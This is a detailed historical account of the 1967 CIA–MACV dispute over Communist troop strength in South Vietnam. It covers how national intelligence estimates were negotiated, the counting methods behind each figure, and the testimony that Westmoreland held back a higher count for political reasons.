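# The 1967 Vietnam order-of-battle dispute: how a disagreement was bargained out of an intelligence estimate, and whether AI analysts could be led the same way

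## The war, the agencies and the making of a national estimate

The 1967 order-of-battle dispute was a disagreement inside the United States government over the number of Communist fighters in South Vietnam. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the number near 500,000. The American military command in Saigon, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), would accept no total above about 300,000. In September 1967 the CIA gave way, and the national intelligence estimate of that November carried the lower count with no CIA dissent. Less than three months later, Communist forces attacked throughout South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. The argument, which had begun in secret cables, then reached the newspapers, a congressional committee and finally a courtroom.

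The war set Communist North Vietnam and its southern allies, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, against the government of South Vietnam and the United States. North Vietnamese soldiers came south to fight beside full-time Viet Cong units, and many villagers fought, carried supplies or kept watch part-time. The war had no front line to follow on a map, so generals and journalists looked to numbers for signs of who was winning.

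### Counting in a war of attrition

An order of battle is a military intelligence staff's running account of an enemy's units, strength and organization. It mattered more than usual in Vietnam because General William Westmoreland, who commanded MACV, was fighting a war of attrition, in which he meant to destroy enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. If the enemy starts a month with S men, recruits or sends south R more, and loses L, its strength at the end of the month is S + R − L. MACV called the moment when L came to exceed R the "crossover point", after which the enemy's army had to shrink.

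President Lyndon Johnson saw the weakness in this plan. According to the secondary account *Crossover Points*, he asked Westmoreland at a meeting on 27 April 1967 whether the enemy could add divisions whenever the Americans did, and where it would all end. Westmoreland answered that a little over two more divisions, for a total of 565,000 American troops, would win the war in perhaps three more years. Another 100,000 men, he said, might shorten that to two.

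When the crossover would come, or whether it already had, depended on the occasion. In the spring of 1967 Westmoreland believed that his forces had reached it in March. By the middle of the year, according to Harold Ford, in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, MACV was predicting that it would come soon. (Ford spent most of his CIA career in the office that wrote national estimates, though he was serving abroad in 1967. His history is on the whole friendly to the agency's working analysts.)

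The definition of the crossover point does not depend on the size of S, but the size of S still mattered to the argument. In the spring of 1967, American officials put enemy dead at 1,500 to 2,000 a week, or 78,000 to 104,000 a year. Those annual losses would be 27 to 36 percent of the 287,000 in MACV's order of battle, which looks crippling, and 16 to 21 percent of a force of 500,000, which looks heavy but bearable.

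The trend in enemy strength also mattered. Recruiting in Viet Cong villages was hard to observe, so the obvious way to check any claim that losses had overtaken replacements was to see whether the running total fell after the crossover. Analysts had now found people whom MACV had never properly counted. Adding them would raise the total from under 300,000 to 500,000 and break the series of figures that supported the claim of progress, even though the increase would be no evidence that the enemy was growing.

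### The agencies and the people

MACV was a field command, and its intelligence staff, the J-2, kept the official order of battle. The CIA was a civilian agency whose head, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), also presided over the other intelligence services. Most CIA officers regarded counting enemy troops as MACV's job until April 1967, when Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara asked the agency for regular assessments of its own. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which began work in 1961, represented military intelligence in Washington and generally defended MACV's numbers.

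The CIA's Office of National Estimates produced judgments for the government as a whole. It had about 30 professional staff, working under a Board of National Estimates made up of senior CIA officers, retired ambassadors and commanders, and scholars. Sherman Kent headed the office from 1952 to the end of 1967.

Ten people recur in the story. The posts come from Ford and from the annotated bibliography of the dispute by the historian Edwin Moïse.

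- General William Westmoreland commanded MACV.
- General Joseph McChristian was his J-2, or intelligence chief, from 1965 to mid-1967.
- General Phillip Davidson took over from McChristian and held the post until 1969.
- Colonel Gains Hawkins ran the order-of-battle branch in Saigon for most of 1967.
- Colonel Daniel Graham was chief of estimates on Davidson's staff.
- Robert Komer left the White House staff in 1967 to become Westmoreland's civilian deputy for pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under government control.
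- Richard Helms was the DCI.
- George Carver, Helms's special assistant for Vietnam, led the Washington side in the negotiations in Saigon.
- George Allen, who worked for Carver, had studied the wars in Indochina since 1949, first for the Army and the DIA.
- Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, argued hardest for a higher count and later took the argument to the public.

### How the government made an estimate

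A national intelligence estimate (NIE) was a judgment that the DCI issued on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. A special estimate (SNIE) answered a particular question. The disputed paper, SNIE 14.3-67, assessed the Vietnamese Communists' ability to keep fighting in South Vietnam. Kent's essay "The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate", finished in 1975, describes how estimates were produced. It appeared in the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*.

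An estimate began with a request, which could come from the President, the Secretary of Defense, the State Department, the DCI or the Board of National Estimates itself. The United States Intelligence Board (USIB), a committee of agency heads chaired by the DCI, had to authorize the work. The Office of National Estimates then drew up terms of reference, a paper that set the subject, the period and the questions, and the agencies sent in contributions. In the 1950s these were often solid written studies. By the later 1960s an afternoon's discussion often replaced them, though the military estimates still relied on written papers from the DIA and, increasingly, from the CIA's own researchers. The office's staff wrote a draft, the Board revised it, and it then went to the agencies.

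In the next stage, called coordination, agency representatives met with the Board and negotiated the draft's wording and figures paragraph by paragraph. Kent recalled that the good ones arrived with sheets on which they had already crossed out the Board's sentences and written their own. A chairman had to judge how much a point mattered, how stubbornly the objector would hold to it, and whether the objector would take it to his chief if he lost. Before the USIB met, the Board gave the DCI a memorandum on the disputes it had failed to settle. The agency heads approved the text or entered dissents, and the DCI signed it. A Vietnam estimate might go to as many as 300 policymakers, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Estimative Products on Vietnam 1948-1975* (2005).

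An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the office produced one in an evening and spent about 30 minutes drafting it. SNIE 14.3-67 was already in draft in June 1967 but did not appear until 13 November.

MACV had no seat on the USIB, so the DIA presented its case there. The intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force had lost their formal membership in the 1964 reorganization, but they still attended as observers and kept the right to record a dissent.

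The estimate belonged to the DCI, however many agencies took part. Kent treats this as the first rule of the system. The other chiefs could argue with the Director, but even a majority of them could not outvote him. Some representatives took years to accept this. Three of them would agree on a position and demand that the text state it and that the Board's view go in a footnote, and the Board would refuse.

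### What an agency could do if it disagreed

The mildest way to settle a disagreement was to change the wording. A representative who disliked a sentence proposed another, and if the difference was small, the Board usually found words that both sides could accept. When the disagreement was about a quantity, changing the wording meant widening the range. Kent admits that these compromises made some of a draft's crisp statements vaguer.

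A representative who failed to get the text changed could take a reservation, a sort of provisional objection. His chief then decided whether to turn it into a dissenting footnote when the USIB met. By custom, dissenters had wide freedom in what they wrote. One director said a dissenter could put in the Lord's Prayer if he liked. But dissenters could not question the sanity or morals of those who supported the text, or boast of having been right before. They also did not always get the placement they wanted. One chairman refused to print a footnote of several hundred words beside the conclusions at the front, where busy readers would see it, and moved most of it back to the body of the paper.

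By Kent's account, agency representatives were very reluctant to dissent in a footnote, and a chairman often had to push them into it. But some services dissented readily when their own record was at stake. The Navy was blockading the South Vietnamese coast, and by its own figures nothing got through. It added a footnote whenever an estimate hinted that supplies were arriving by sea, however gently the Board phrased it. Kent was not a neutral witness, since he had been on the other side of most of these disputes, and he grants that the former dissenters might find his account offensive.

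An agency could also dissent from an entire estimate. This could take up the other agencies' time and try their patience, but it did not stop publication. When Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, wanted an estimate on Laos withdrawn in the early 1960s, he threatened to get an order from the White House. The acting chairman told him he was welcome to dissent from the whole estimate and continued the meeting.

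Kent thought the footnote was indispensable. Without it, he argued, the agencies would have had to negotiate every controversial estimate down to a compromise they could all accept, which would have produced "meaningless platitudes". If the DCI had forced his own text on them, they would have rebelled, and there would soon have been no national estimates. The footnote allowed the text to make a clear claim while still showing the reader who rejected it.

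Under these rules, the Director could not dissent from the estimate, because it was his own. His deputy had held a separate seat on the USIB since 1961 and spoke there for the CIA, but Kent thought it absurd for the deputy to dissent in the agency's name from the Director's paper, and neither of the deputies Kent served under after the change tried it. A CIA analyst who thought his Director had accepted a wrong figure could write memoranda or resign, but he could not add a dissenting footnote to the estimate. The absence of a CIA dissent from SNIE 14.3-67 is therefore no evidence that the agency's analysts had accepted MACV's view.

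Helms, by contrast, could publish the CIA's figure under the rules and leave the DIA to object in a footnote. He also had a precedent for printing two views on equal terms. In February 1956 Allen Dulles, then DCI, disagreed with all his colleagues about how the Arab states would react if the United States sent arms to Israel. He invited them to put the majority's opinion in one paragraph of the text and set out his own in the next.

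A Director could also use his authority to make an estimate less accurate, as had happened with Vietnam four years before the order-of-battle dispute. In February 1963 the agencies' representatives submitted a draft, NIE 53-63, that stressed poor morale, weak leadership and Communist penetration of the South Vietnamese army. According to Ford, John McCone, then DCI, sent it back and told the Board to seek the views of senior policymakers. The version of 17 April found that Communist progress had been "blunted" and that the situation was improving, but the situation began to get much worse that same spring.

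### False consensus, compromise and persuasion

A false consensus is a joint text that states or implies that its authors agree when they do not. Joint texts come out of compromise, so without some care the term would cover every document written by a committee.

Suppose army analysts put an enemy force at 500,000 and navy analysts put it at 300,000. The navy analysts show that the army counted some villages twice, and the army analysts check and now believe the lower figure. A joint estimate of 300,000 then reflects real agreement, because the evidence changed the army analysts' minds. Kent often saw a representative arrive with a far-fetched argument that failed as the others went through the evidence with him.

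If neither staff changes its mind, the two can still write an honest compromise. They might give a range from 300,000 to 500,000 and explain why they differ, or print both figures and name the service that holds each. Everyone can then sign the text without misstating what they believe, and the reader learns that there is a dispute.

The consensus is false if the estimate gives 300,000, the army analysts still believe 500,000, and the reader cannot tell that they disagree. If the analysts had been persuaded, they would believe the lower figure themselves. Readers cannot tell which happened from the document alone. They would also need to know what the analysts would have written by themselves and what reason they would give for the change.

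Omission is harder to judge. Two staffs that cannot agree on the size of a militia may agree to leave it out of the total. Every sentence in their text can then be true, and both staffs can believe all of it, yet a hurried reader may come away with a total that one staff thinks is far too low. The text's honesty depends on how plainly it says that the militia was left out, and whether it says so where people will read it. Much of the later argument about SNIE 14.3-67 was about these two questions.

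### Outline of events

The dates from March 1968 onward follow Moïse, except for the settlement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1966 | Adams studies captured documents and reports from the field, and by December concludes that the enemy has about 600,000 people under arms or in support |
| February 1967 | Military and civilian analysts meet in Honolulu to agree on definitions and methods of counting |
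| May 1967 | The CIA tells the State Department that the enemy total is probably in the 500,000 range |
| June 1967 | Helms calls the agencies together over the draft of SNIE 14.3-67 and tells them to reach agreement |
| September 1967 | Carver's team negotiates with MACV in Saigon and accepts a count close to MACV's |
| 13 November 1967 | The DCI issues SNIE 14.3-67 |
| End of January 1968 | Communist forces launch the Tet Offensive |
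| 19 March 1968 | *The New York Times* reports the dispute, using documents that Daniel Ellsberg had leaked to Neil Sheehan |
| May 1975 | Adams publishes his charges in *Harper's* |
| Late 1975 | A House committee under Representative Otis Pike holds hearings |
| 23 January 1982 | CBS broadcasts "The Uncounted Enemy: A Vietnam Deception"; Westmoreland later sues the network, Adams and several CBS employees for libel |
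| October 1984 | The trial opens in New York |
| February 1985 | The parties settle before the jury can reach a verdict |

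## How the enemy was counted, and why the counts differed

In May 1967 MACV and the CIA sorted the enemy into the same groups, but their totals differed by about 200,000 people. Their counts of the full-time soldiers who did most of the heavy fighting were nearly the same. Almost all of the difference was in the counts of supply troops, village fighters and party workers, whom American intelligence had barely studied before 1966.

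The CIA (1967) set the two counts side by side in a paper of 23 May, *The Vietnam Situation*. The last two columns of the table give the figures each side took into the September negotiations. Those figures come from the CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975), which the agency prepared after Adams went public.

| Category | MACV, May 1967 | CIA, May 1967 | Washington draft, August 1967 | MACV, September 1967 |
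|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forces | 115,000 | 115,000, perhaps more | 121,000 | 119,000 |
| Administrative services | 25,000 | 75,000–100,000 | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 |
| Guerrillas | 113,000, with self-defense forces | about 200,000, with self-defense forces | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 |
| Self-defense and secret self-defense forces | in the line above | in the line above | 120,000, with a youth labor corps | no number |
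| Political cadres | 39,000 | about 80,000 | 90,000 | 85,000 |
| Total | 292,000 | "500,000 range" | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 |

The CIA's figures for May add up to between 470,000 and 495,000, and the agency rounded the total upward. Village forces account for about 87,000 of the difference from MACV's total, administrative services for 50,000 to 75,000, and political cadres for about 41,000.

### Regular forces and the troops behind them

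Regular soldiers were the easiest to count because they served in units with names, commanders and histories. Main force units came under the Communists' southern headquarters (COSVN), its military regions or commands in the North, and local force units came under a province or district. MACV's analysts accepted a unit into the order of battle only with hard proof, such as prisoners from it or a certain number of official documents from its headquarters. By mid-May 1967 they had accepted 196 battalions, 102 of them North Vietnamese, and 207 companies and 69 platoons that were separate from the battalions.

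This rule kept rumors out of the count but delayed it, sometimes by six months. On 12 and 13 May MACV obtained documents showing that the North Vietnamese 9th Regiment had arrived in early March and fought near Quang Tri City in April. This evidence still did not meet the rule, so MACV left the regiment out of the total. In the same two weeks MACV accepted the 325th Division, and the count of regulars rose from about 110,000 to 115,000. The timing of that increase reflected when MACV accepted the evidence rather than when the troops arrived.

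MACV also used a narrower range of evidence than the CIA. It worked mainly from prisoner reports and from documents classified at the low level of Confidential, and it generally left out intercepted radio signals. The CIA's *The Probable Strength of the Viet Cong*, dated 31 January 1968, listed the exclusion of certain kinds of evidence as one reason the count of regular forces was too low.

The CIA paper of May 1967 compares the two standards to two ways of valuing a house. A tax assessor records only what he can prove and arrives at a low figure, while a seller wants to know what the house would sell for. An order of battle was like the assessor's figure, while an estimate, in the CIA's usage, also included a reasoned number for the gaps in the evidence. The choice of standard made a large difference even before anyone argued about militia. In June 1966 the CIA had called MACV's figures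 generally accurate but suggested that less cautious rules might raise them by a third.

Strict counting rules distort an estimate most where there is little evidence, because an analyst who has no proof of a unit enters zero for it. MACV, for example, counted 25,000 troops in the administrative services, which were the staffs, medics, signallers and supply troops who supported the fighting units. That figure covered fewer than a dozen provincial staffs and no district staffs, although the Viet Cong divided South Vietnam into 36 provinces and more than 200 districts, and nearly every one must have had some sort of headquarters. For sixteen provinces, analysts had no detailed information on administrative service troops.

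The CIA filled these gaps by scaling up from a small number of documents, which gave it a range of 75,000 to 100,000. Its analysts then checked the result against the American forces in Vietnam, which had at least six support soldiers for each man in combat. The top of the CIA's range meant about one for each regular soldier, so the estimate was not absurdly high, but the comparison could not show that it was accurate.

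In August 1967, a senior order-of-battle specialist at MACV reached a similar number by a different method. He guessed that the Viet Cong's tables of organization would allow for as many as 100,000 support troops. Adams reported this guess in the CIA's *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967), a protest he filed four days before the estimate appeared. He added that real units fall short of their tables, and that Viet Cong infantry stood at about 70 percent of theirs. If support units were equally short of men, 100,000 places would mean 70,000 people, while MACV was by then offering a figure of 29,000.

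### The village forces

MACV used the word "irregulars" for guerrillas, self-defense forces and secret self-defense forces, who fought under village and hamlet organizations. They had no regimental numbers to look up, and many of the captured provincial records were plainly estimates by local officials. For most of the war MACV had used a South Vietnamese figure for their number.

Adams traced that figure's history in the CIA's *History of Strength Estimates of Viet Cong Irregulars* (1968). In 1963 MACV lowered its estimate to 80,000–100,000 and then to 60,000–80,000, citing enemy casualties and the government's program of fortified hamlets. Adams asserted, without giving evidence, that MACV also lowered it so that the total would fall even as MACV added men to its count of the regular forces. MACV raised the figure again in 1964, after the fall of President Ngo Dinh Diem threw the South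 into disorder. Late that year it merged its order of battle with the South Vietnamese army's and adopted the army's numbers.

These gave 103,573 irregulars in early 1965, made up of 34,315 guerrillas, 35,661 self-defense militia and 33,597 secret self-defense members. In May 1966 the South Vietnamese produced a new number, 112,760, with no breakdown. MACV adopted it and kept it for about sixteen months. Both numbers were more precise than the evidence justified. George Allen later said that MACV's estimate was still essentially a "guesstimate" that his own DIA team had made in Saigon early in 1962. According to Adams, American intelligence did no research on the size of the irregular forces between 1962 and September 1966, although American troops had begun arriving in large numbers in March 1965.

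Captured Viet Cong papers suggested much higher numbers. One from COSVN, apparently written in April 1965, implied 200,000 to 225,000 guerrillas and militia. Another from a year later implied 330,000, of whom 180,000 were guerrillas.

In September 1966 the CIA sent MACV a draft paper by Adams arguing that the official number should at least double. MACV responded by asking its people in the provinces for new estimates, which they based on the kind of Viet Cong organization in each village and hamlet, the population density, the amount of military activity and the degree of Communist control. These estimates were more judgment than counting, but the people making them at least lived nearby. By February 1967 their reports added up to 198,000 irregulars, about 65,000 of them guerrillas. In May the CIA thought the true number was probably no lower and might be considerably higher.

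On 18 May 1967 MACV and the South Vietnamese Joint General Staff completed an estimate of the irregular forces. According to Moïse, it greatly increased the figures for guerrillas, self-defense forces and secret self-defense forces. McChristian sent it to Komer three days later, and Komer asked the CIA to evaluate it. The South Vietnamese had supplied the old figure of 112,760, so their part in the new study left very little evidence for it. MACV still kept that figure in its official count through the summer.

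MACV's analysts kept the figures in their own working papers well above 112,760. A draft study of 1 September put the irregulars at 185,000. Adams separately reported figures from MACV that month that add up to the same total: 65,000 guerrillas, 100,000 ordinary self-defense militia and 20,000 secret self-defense militia. So before the Saigon conference met, the MACV specialists' total for the village forces had come close to the CIA's "200,000 range".

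### The political cadres

The figure of 39,000 political cadres dated from early 1965 and left out the hamlets, where most cadres probably served. An unofficial MACV calculation that included the hamlets gave 80,000 to 120,000, and South Vietnamese estimates ran as high as 150,000. A CIA study found at least 20,000 people in the Viet Cong security service alone.

Two problems also made the CIA's higher total of 500,000 less secure. A party official in a hamlet might also command its militia, and an analyst who added up the categories would count him twice. The CIA admitted that it did not know how many cadres were already counted under another heading. It also had evidence that the Communists had recently drawn heavily on their political organization to replace soldiers, but it could not estimate how many people had moved.

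MACV's order of battle, however, had no category for the Communists' "Assault Youths", which lowered its total. This corps had existed since 1965. Its members were partly armed and often in uniform, and they carried supplies for the regular forces and served as a pool of replacements. The CIA roughly guessed that they numbered in the low tens of thousands.

### How Adams got his numbers

In *Vietnam Cover-up* (1975), his article for *Harper's*, Adams described how he first concluded that the Viet Cong were about to collapse. The CIA had asked him to assess enemy morale, and in early 1966 he went to Saigon to study statistics on defectors. The agency's station chief told him that the statistics were worthless and that he should read captured documents. Among them he found unit rosters. One listed 77 men, of whom 60 were present for duty. Of the 17 absent, two had malaria, two were on training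 courses and 13 had deserted.

Adams collected a stack of these rosters and scaled up the desertions to the whole enemy force. The unit of 77 is enough to show the method:

1. The share of deserters is 13 ÷ 77, or about 17 percent.
2. The official strength of the enemy was then 270,000, and 17 percent of that is about 46,000.
3. If the roster recorded a year's desertions, the enemy was losing 46,000 deserters a year. If it recorded six months', the yearly figure was about 91,000.

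With his larger set of rosters, Adams never got a figure below 50,000 a year and once got 100,000. The Americans also believed that they were killing, wounding or capturing almost 150,000 a year. The two figures added up to 200,000 to 250,000 losses a year from a force of 270,000, and Adams concluded that such an army could hardly last more than another year or two. Admiral William Raborn, then Director of Central Intelligence, called Adams in to brief him on the finding.

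This calculation could have been wrong for several reasons. The result could double depending on the period a roster covered. The Americans captured papers from units they had fought or whose camps they had overrun, and men may have deserted those units more often than others. A deserter who went home and joined the village militia was still in the war. The 270,000 also included militia who already lived at home, so a desertion rate from a full-time unit could hardly apply to them.

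Adams himself found the error in the enemy total of 270,000. The CIA had sent him back to Saigon with four psychiatrists, who asked CIA officers in the provinces about enemy morale and decided that it was good. The South Vietnamese government was then in one of its periodic crises. Adams still believed the casualty and desertion figures, so he began to doubt the total, which Allen had already told him was suspect. Casualties of 150,000 a year would be 56 percent of a force of 270,000, but 32 percent of one of 470,000.

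On 19 August 1966 the CIA analyst Sam Adams read a captured report from the Viet Cong headquarters in Binh Dinh province. It listed just over 50,000 guerrillas and militia in the province, while the American order of battle listed only 4,500. For Phu Yen province he found 11,000, compared with 1,400 in the order of battle. Three days later he wrote a memorandum saying the official total might be 200,000 too low.

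The reports from these two provinces were strong evidence that the official count of irregulars was badly wrong, but they were a poor basis for a national figure. Together the provinces had about ten times as many irregulars as the official count listed there. Multiplying the official national figure of 103,573 by ten gives more than a million, three times what the highest of the captured national documents implied. To estimate the national total, Adams needed COSVN's own national figures. One of these put the irregulars at about 200,000 in early 1965, with plans to reach 300,000 by the end of the year.

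By December 1966 Adams had written a study with 83 footnotes, mostly to captured documents, that estimated 250,000 to 300,000 irregulars. CIA representatives gave MACV a draft at the Honolulu conference, but the agency never published the study, saying that MACV was about to publish its own. Adams now put all enemy forces at 600,000. The "500,000 range" that the CIA adopted in May 1967 was lower partly because it included only about 200,000 irregulars. Adams's colleagues generally agreed that MACV's count was much too low, but according to the CIA's 1975 statement, most thought the evidence was too thin to be as certain as he was.

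Analysts had reason to question the numbers in the documents, because a local official might inflate them to look good, or understate them so that his superiors would not take his men for larger units. Adams thought the Viet Cong kept essentially honest personnel records. But the estimate called a report of 170,000 to 180,000 guerrillas in early 1966 "almost certainly exaggerated", and put the number in 1967 at 70,000 to 90,000.

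In his November memorandum for the CIA, Adams tested this against population figures. If there really had been 170,000 guerrillas, the drafters' range meant that 47 to 59 percent of them had gone in less than two years. South Vietnamese figures showed that the population under Viet Cong control had fallen by 31 percent over roughly the same period, from about 3.36 million to 2.31 million. If the guerrillas had declined at the same rate, about 117,000 would have remained, and Adams wanted the top of the range raised to at least 120,000.

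The test assumes that the Viet Cong drew the same share of the population into the guerrillas as before. Adams argued that the share might have risen, since many of those leaving Communist areas were children and old people. But guerrillas also died in battle and moved up into regular units, so their numbers could have fallen faster than the population. Adams granted that the early figure might be inflated, but doubted that it was by much.

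### Who counted as a soldier

Adams recalled that until about June 1967 the two sides argued over how many people belonged in each category but had no serious quarrel over the categories themselves (Adams 1984, *Interview I*). He recorded the interview for the Johnson Library shortly before the libel trial in which he was a defendant. After McChristian left Saigon, MACV began to argue for removing the self-defense and secret self-defense forces from the total.

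MACV had a serious argument for leaving the militia out of the total. They were part-time, mostly unarmed and tied to their own villages, and they could not mount an offensive. A general who wants to know what might attack him next month learns little from a total that counts an elderly sentry the same as a North Vietnamese infantryman. MACV also said it did not know enough about the militia to estimate their number.

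The CIA accepted much of this. In its 1975 statement it agreed that MACV's list of regulars, support troops and armed guerrillas was a reasonable definition of the combat threat, and that any total including militia needed an explanation of how little some of them could do. But the United States was trying to defeat an insurgency, and the militia were part of the organization that sustained it. They guarded the villages where the Viet Cong found food and recruits.

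The militia also killed Americans. Adams said that mines and booby traps had caused about 3 percent of American casualties in the Second World War and about 33 percent in Vietnam, and that laying them was the militia's main job. He conceded that other people laid some of them. Even if the militia laid only half, they would have caused about one in six American casualties in Vietnam. A militia member who laid mines was dangerous whether or not he carried a rifle. According to Adams, McChristian and Hawkins, the officers responsible for MACV's count until that summer, agreed that the self-defense forces belonged in it.

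MACV's claim that it knew too little to give a number was weaker. Its own intelligence staff had just estimated 100,000 self-defense and 20,000 secret self-defense members, and Adams saw no reason to think those figures were less reliable than others in the estimate. The number of support troops was at least as uncertain, yet MACV was willing to print a figure for them.

Historians still disagree about how much the definitions mattered. James Wirtz argued in a 1991 article that the whole debate came from the organizations' different definitions of a combatant. Moïse calls this a misunderstanding, and the figures mostly support him. In May 1967 both sides still counted the militia, yet their totals were about 200,000 apart, so definitions cannot explain that gap. By September definitions could explain most of the remaining gap, because 120,000 of the 133,000 to 193,000 people in dispute were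 people MACV would not count.

The change of definition also kept MACV's total nearly level, at 292,000 in May and 298,000 in September. Between those months the command accepted 46,000 more political cadres and small increases in regular and support troops, but it replaced its count of 113,000 irregulars with one of 65,000 guerrillas, a cut of 48,000.

### Subtracting the dead

Leaving the militia out of the total created a problem with the casualty figures. The attrition calculation, starting strength plus recruits minus losses, works only if all three figures cover the same groups of people. American units counted bodies after a fight, but their counts did not separate militia from other dead. Adams said that half the dead wore black pajamas and that it was very hard to tell who they had been.

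MACV's September figures gave 213,000 regulars, support troops and guerrillas. This example assumes that they left out another 120,000 militia and that the enemy then lost 150,000 people in a year, killed, wounded or captured. It also assumes, to keep the arithmetic easy, that a third of those lost were militia. The counted forces would then have lost 100,000 and stand at 113,000 before replacements. An analyst who subtracted all 150,000 would get 63,000, because he would have taken 50,000 militia away from a total that never included them. The enemy would appear to be shrinking faster than it was, and the error would double if he did the same the next year.

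Recruitment figures could hide part of the mistake, because an analyst who subtracted militia losses might also add militia recruits, which would cancel some of the error. The CIA's May 1967 paper used a MACV estimate that the Communists could recruit up to 7,000 people a month in the South for regular and irregular forces combined. To remove the error entirely, an analyst had to put the militia back into the total or exclude them from both losses and recruits. Only the first was practical, because the body count didn't separate militia from other dead.

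General William DePuy faced a version of this sum on 25 March 1968, when he briefed a group of President Johnson's outside advisers at the State Department. Adams described the briefing in his interview, paraphrasing a book by Herbert Schandler. DePuy said that American and allied forces had killed 80,000 of the enemy, out of a strength of about 240,000. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, asked how many men were wounded for each one killed. DePuy thought it was about ten, but agreed that three seriously wounded was a fair figure for the Viet Cong. Goldberg asked, "Who the hell are we fighting out there?", because 240,000 seriously wounded and 80,000 dead made 320,000 casualties in an army of 240,000.

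Adams took the exchange as proof that the official total was too low. By then the order of battle left out the self-defense forces, so any militia among the 80,000 dead had not been counted in the 240,000. But the count of the dead and the ratio of wounded to killed may also have been too high, and some of the wounded would have returned to their units. Raising the total to 500,000 does not remove the difficulty, because losses of 320,000 would still have been 64 percent of a force that was still fighting.

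## How a ceiling became a negotiating position

In February 1967 MACV's analysts agreed with the other agencies that the official count of the enemy was too low. By August they were defending a total just under 300,000, which some of them did not believe. Documents from 1967 show what happened to the figures and why senior officers wanted to hold them down. Historians rely mostly on later accounts from officers for what Westmoreland said when he first saw the higher figures and for the orders inside his intelligence staff. The officers gave these accounts between 1981 and 1985, in interviews for the CBS documentary and in the libel suit that followed.

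### The Honolulu conference

In January 1967, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained about "the contradictory order of battle and infiltration statistics" in documents in circulation. (Infiltration meant the movement of North Vietnamese soldiers into the South.) He told General Joseph Carroll, head of the DIA, to call a conference. It opened on 6 February at Camp Smith in Hawaii, the headquarters of the Pacific Command, through which MACV reported to Washington. The CIA, the DIA, MACV and several other offices sent people with instructions to agree on definitions and methods for some fifteen questions.

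*A Function of Command*, Mescall's (1995) doctoral thesis on the DIA, reconstructs the positions they took. Everyone agreed that MACV's count was too low. At this stage, MACV and the Pacific Command wanted modest increases in every category, while the CIA and the DIA, the military's own intelligence agency in Washington, wanted large ones. A month earlier, the DIA had thought the total, then about 277,000, should rise by roughly 100,000, and the CIA had thought it should double.

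Hawkins spoke for MACV's analysts. McChristian had ordered new studies of the militia and the political cadres after he saw Adams's work, and Hawkins had the early results. By Adams's account, Hawkins told the conference there were "a lot more of these little bastards out there than we thought". He was ready to accept 198,000 irregulars, the total from the provincial reports, in place of the official 112,760. Adams left Hawaii thinking he had won, because "everybody's beginning to use real numbers".

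But the delegates left the new figure unofficial. They still disagreed about how many Viet Cong deserted and about whether groups such as the Assault Youths belonged among the irregulars. MACV would keep printing the old number until it finished its studies.

### The cable to Washington

By mid-May, McChristian and Hawkins were ready to raise the count. According to Mescall, they now put the enemy total at about 500,000, and McChristian drafted a cable to tell the Pacific Command and the Joint Chiefs. He took it to Westmoreland first.

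McChristian described the meeting to a jury in February 1985, according to *Cable on enemy strength halted by Westmoreland, his intelligence chief says* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1985). He testified that Westmoreland read the draft, looked up and said, "If I send this cable to Washington, it will create a political bombshell." Westmoreland then told McChristian to leave the draft with him because he wanted to go over it. McChristian said Westmoreland had raised no concern except the political one.

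Hawkins also briefed Westmoreland on the figures that month, and Mescall dates the last briefing to 28 May. The Los Angeles Times reported Hawkins's account in *Superiors Ordered Him to Reduce Figures on Viet Enemy Strength, Officer Testifies* (1985). Hawkins could not recall the exact words, but he said Westmoreland had in substance called the figures politically unacceptable. He said Westmoreland had asked what he would tell the President and Congress, and how the press would react. Hawkins added that Westmoreland never objected to the methods used to produce the figures.

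Westmoreland said that he did not recall the briefing of 28 May and that he had declined to endorse the new figures because they needed more analysis. In a letter that McChristian received on 2 March 1982, some five weeks after the CBS broadcast, he wrote of "my demurring in increasing the OB, without further analysis". The letter makes it hard to doubt that he held back an increase, but his reason remains in dispute. Mescall thinks that the evidence clearly supports McChristian. Two officers remembered much the same reaction, but they testified almost eighteen years later. Westmoreland's lawyer also pointed out that McChristian had not quoted the "bombshell" remark when CBS interviewed him in 1981. McChristian replied that he had not wanted to air dirty laundry in public.

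The size of the increase in the cable is also uncertain. *Time* described it as a proposal to "virtually double" the official estimate of enemy troops. *CBS and the Defendants Battle Back*, a history of the trial, quotes McChristian as saying that his staff's evidence on the militia raised the figures "by a magnitude of almost two to one". MACV's total of 292,000 would have risen to about 405,000 if only the irregulars doubled, or to 584,000 if everything did. Either number would have embarrassed Westmoreland, who had told the President that spring that the enemy had 285,000 men. He had also said that American forces appeared to have reached the crossover point everywhere except in the two northern provinces.

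Westmoreland kept the increase out of the official count by refusing to endorse the revised estimate, but other parts of the government already knew about the higher figures. Komer had given the CIA the new study of the irregulars. Moïse's list of trial documents includes two June messages between Westmoreland and his superior at the Pacific Command, Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, both entitled "Revised Strength Estimate of Viet Cong Irregular Forces", so Sharp knew within weeks that MACV had a revised estimate.

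### A second count and a new intelligence chief

Meanwhile, in April, McNamara had asked the CIA for regular assessments of enemy strength and arranged to receive them without MACV's or the DIA's agreement. He had done the same for the bombing of North Vietnam the year before. He wanted people who were not running the operations to judge them. He later explained that he did not think the DIA was trying to deceive him, but that people tended to see their own operations through "rose colored glasses".

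His request made any disagreement more awkward, since the Secretary of Defense might now see two totals 200,000 apart. The disagreement also offended the officers, who believed that civilians in Washington were telling them how many men they faced in a war in which their own troops were dying. R. Jack Smith, who ran the CIA's analytical side, recalled that no civilian intelligence organization had ever challenged an army in the field about its order of battle.

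On 1 June Davidson replaced McChristian as J-2. McChristian had been in Saigon for almost two years, so a routine rotation would explain his departure, but MACV lost the senior officer who had sponsored the revision. Davidson doubted that the irregulars were increasing or that they were much of a military threat. His chief of estimates, Graham, argued in a memorandum that American forces had reached the crossover point that month. A much higher count of enemy forces would have undercut that claim.

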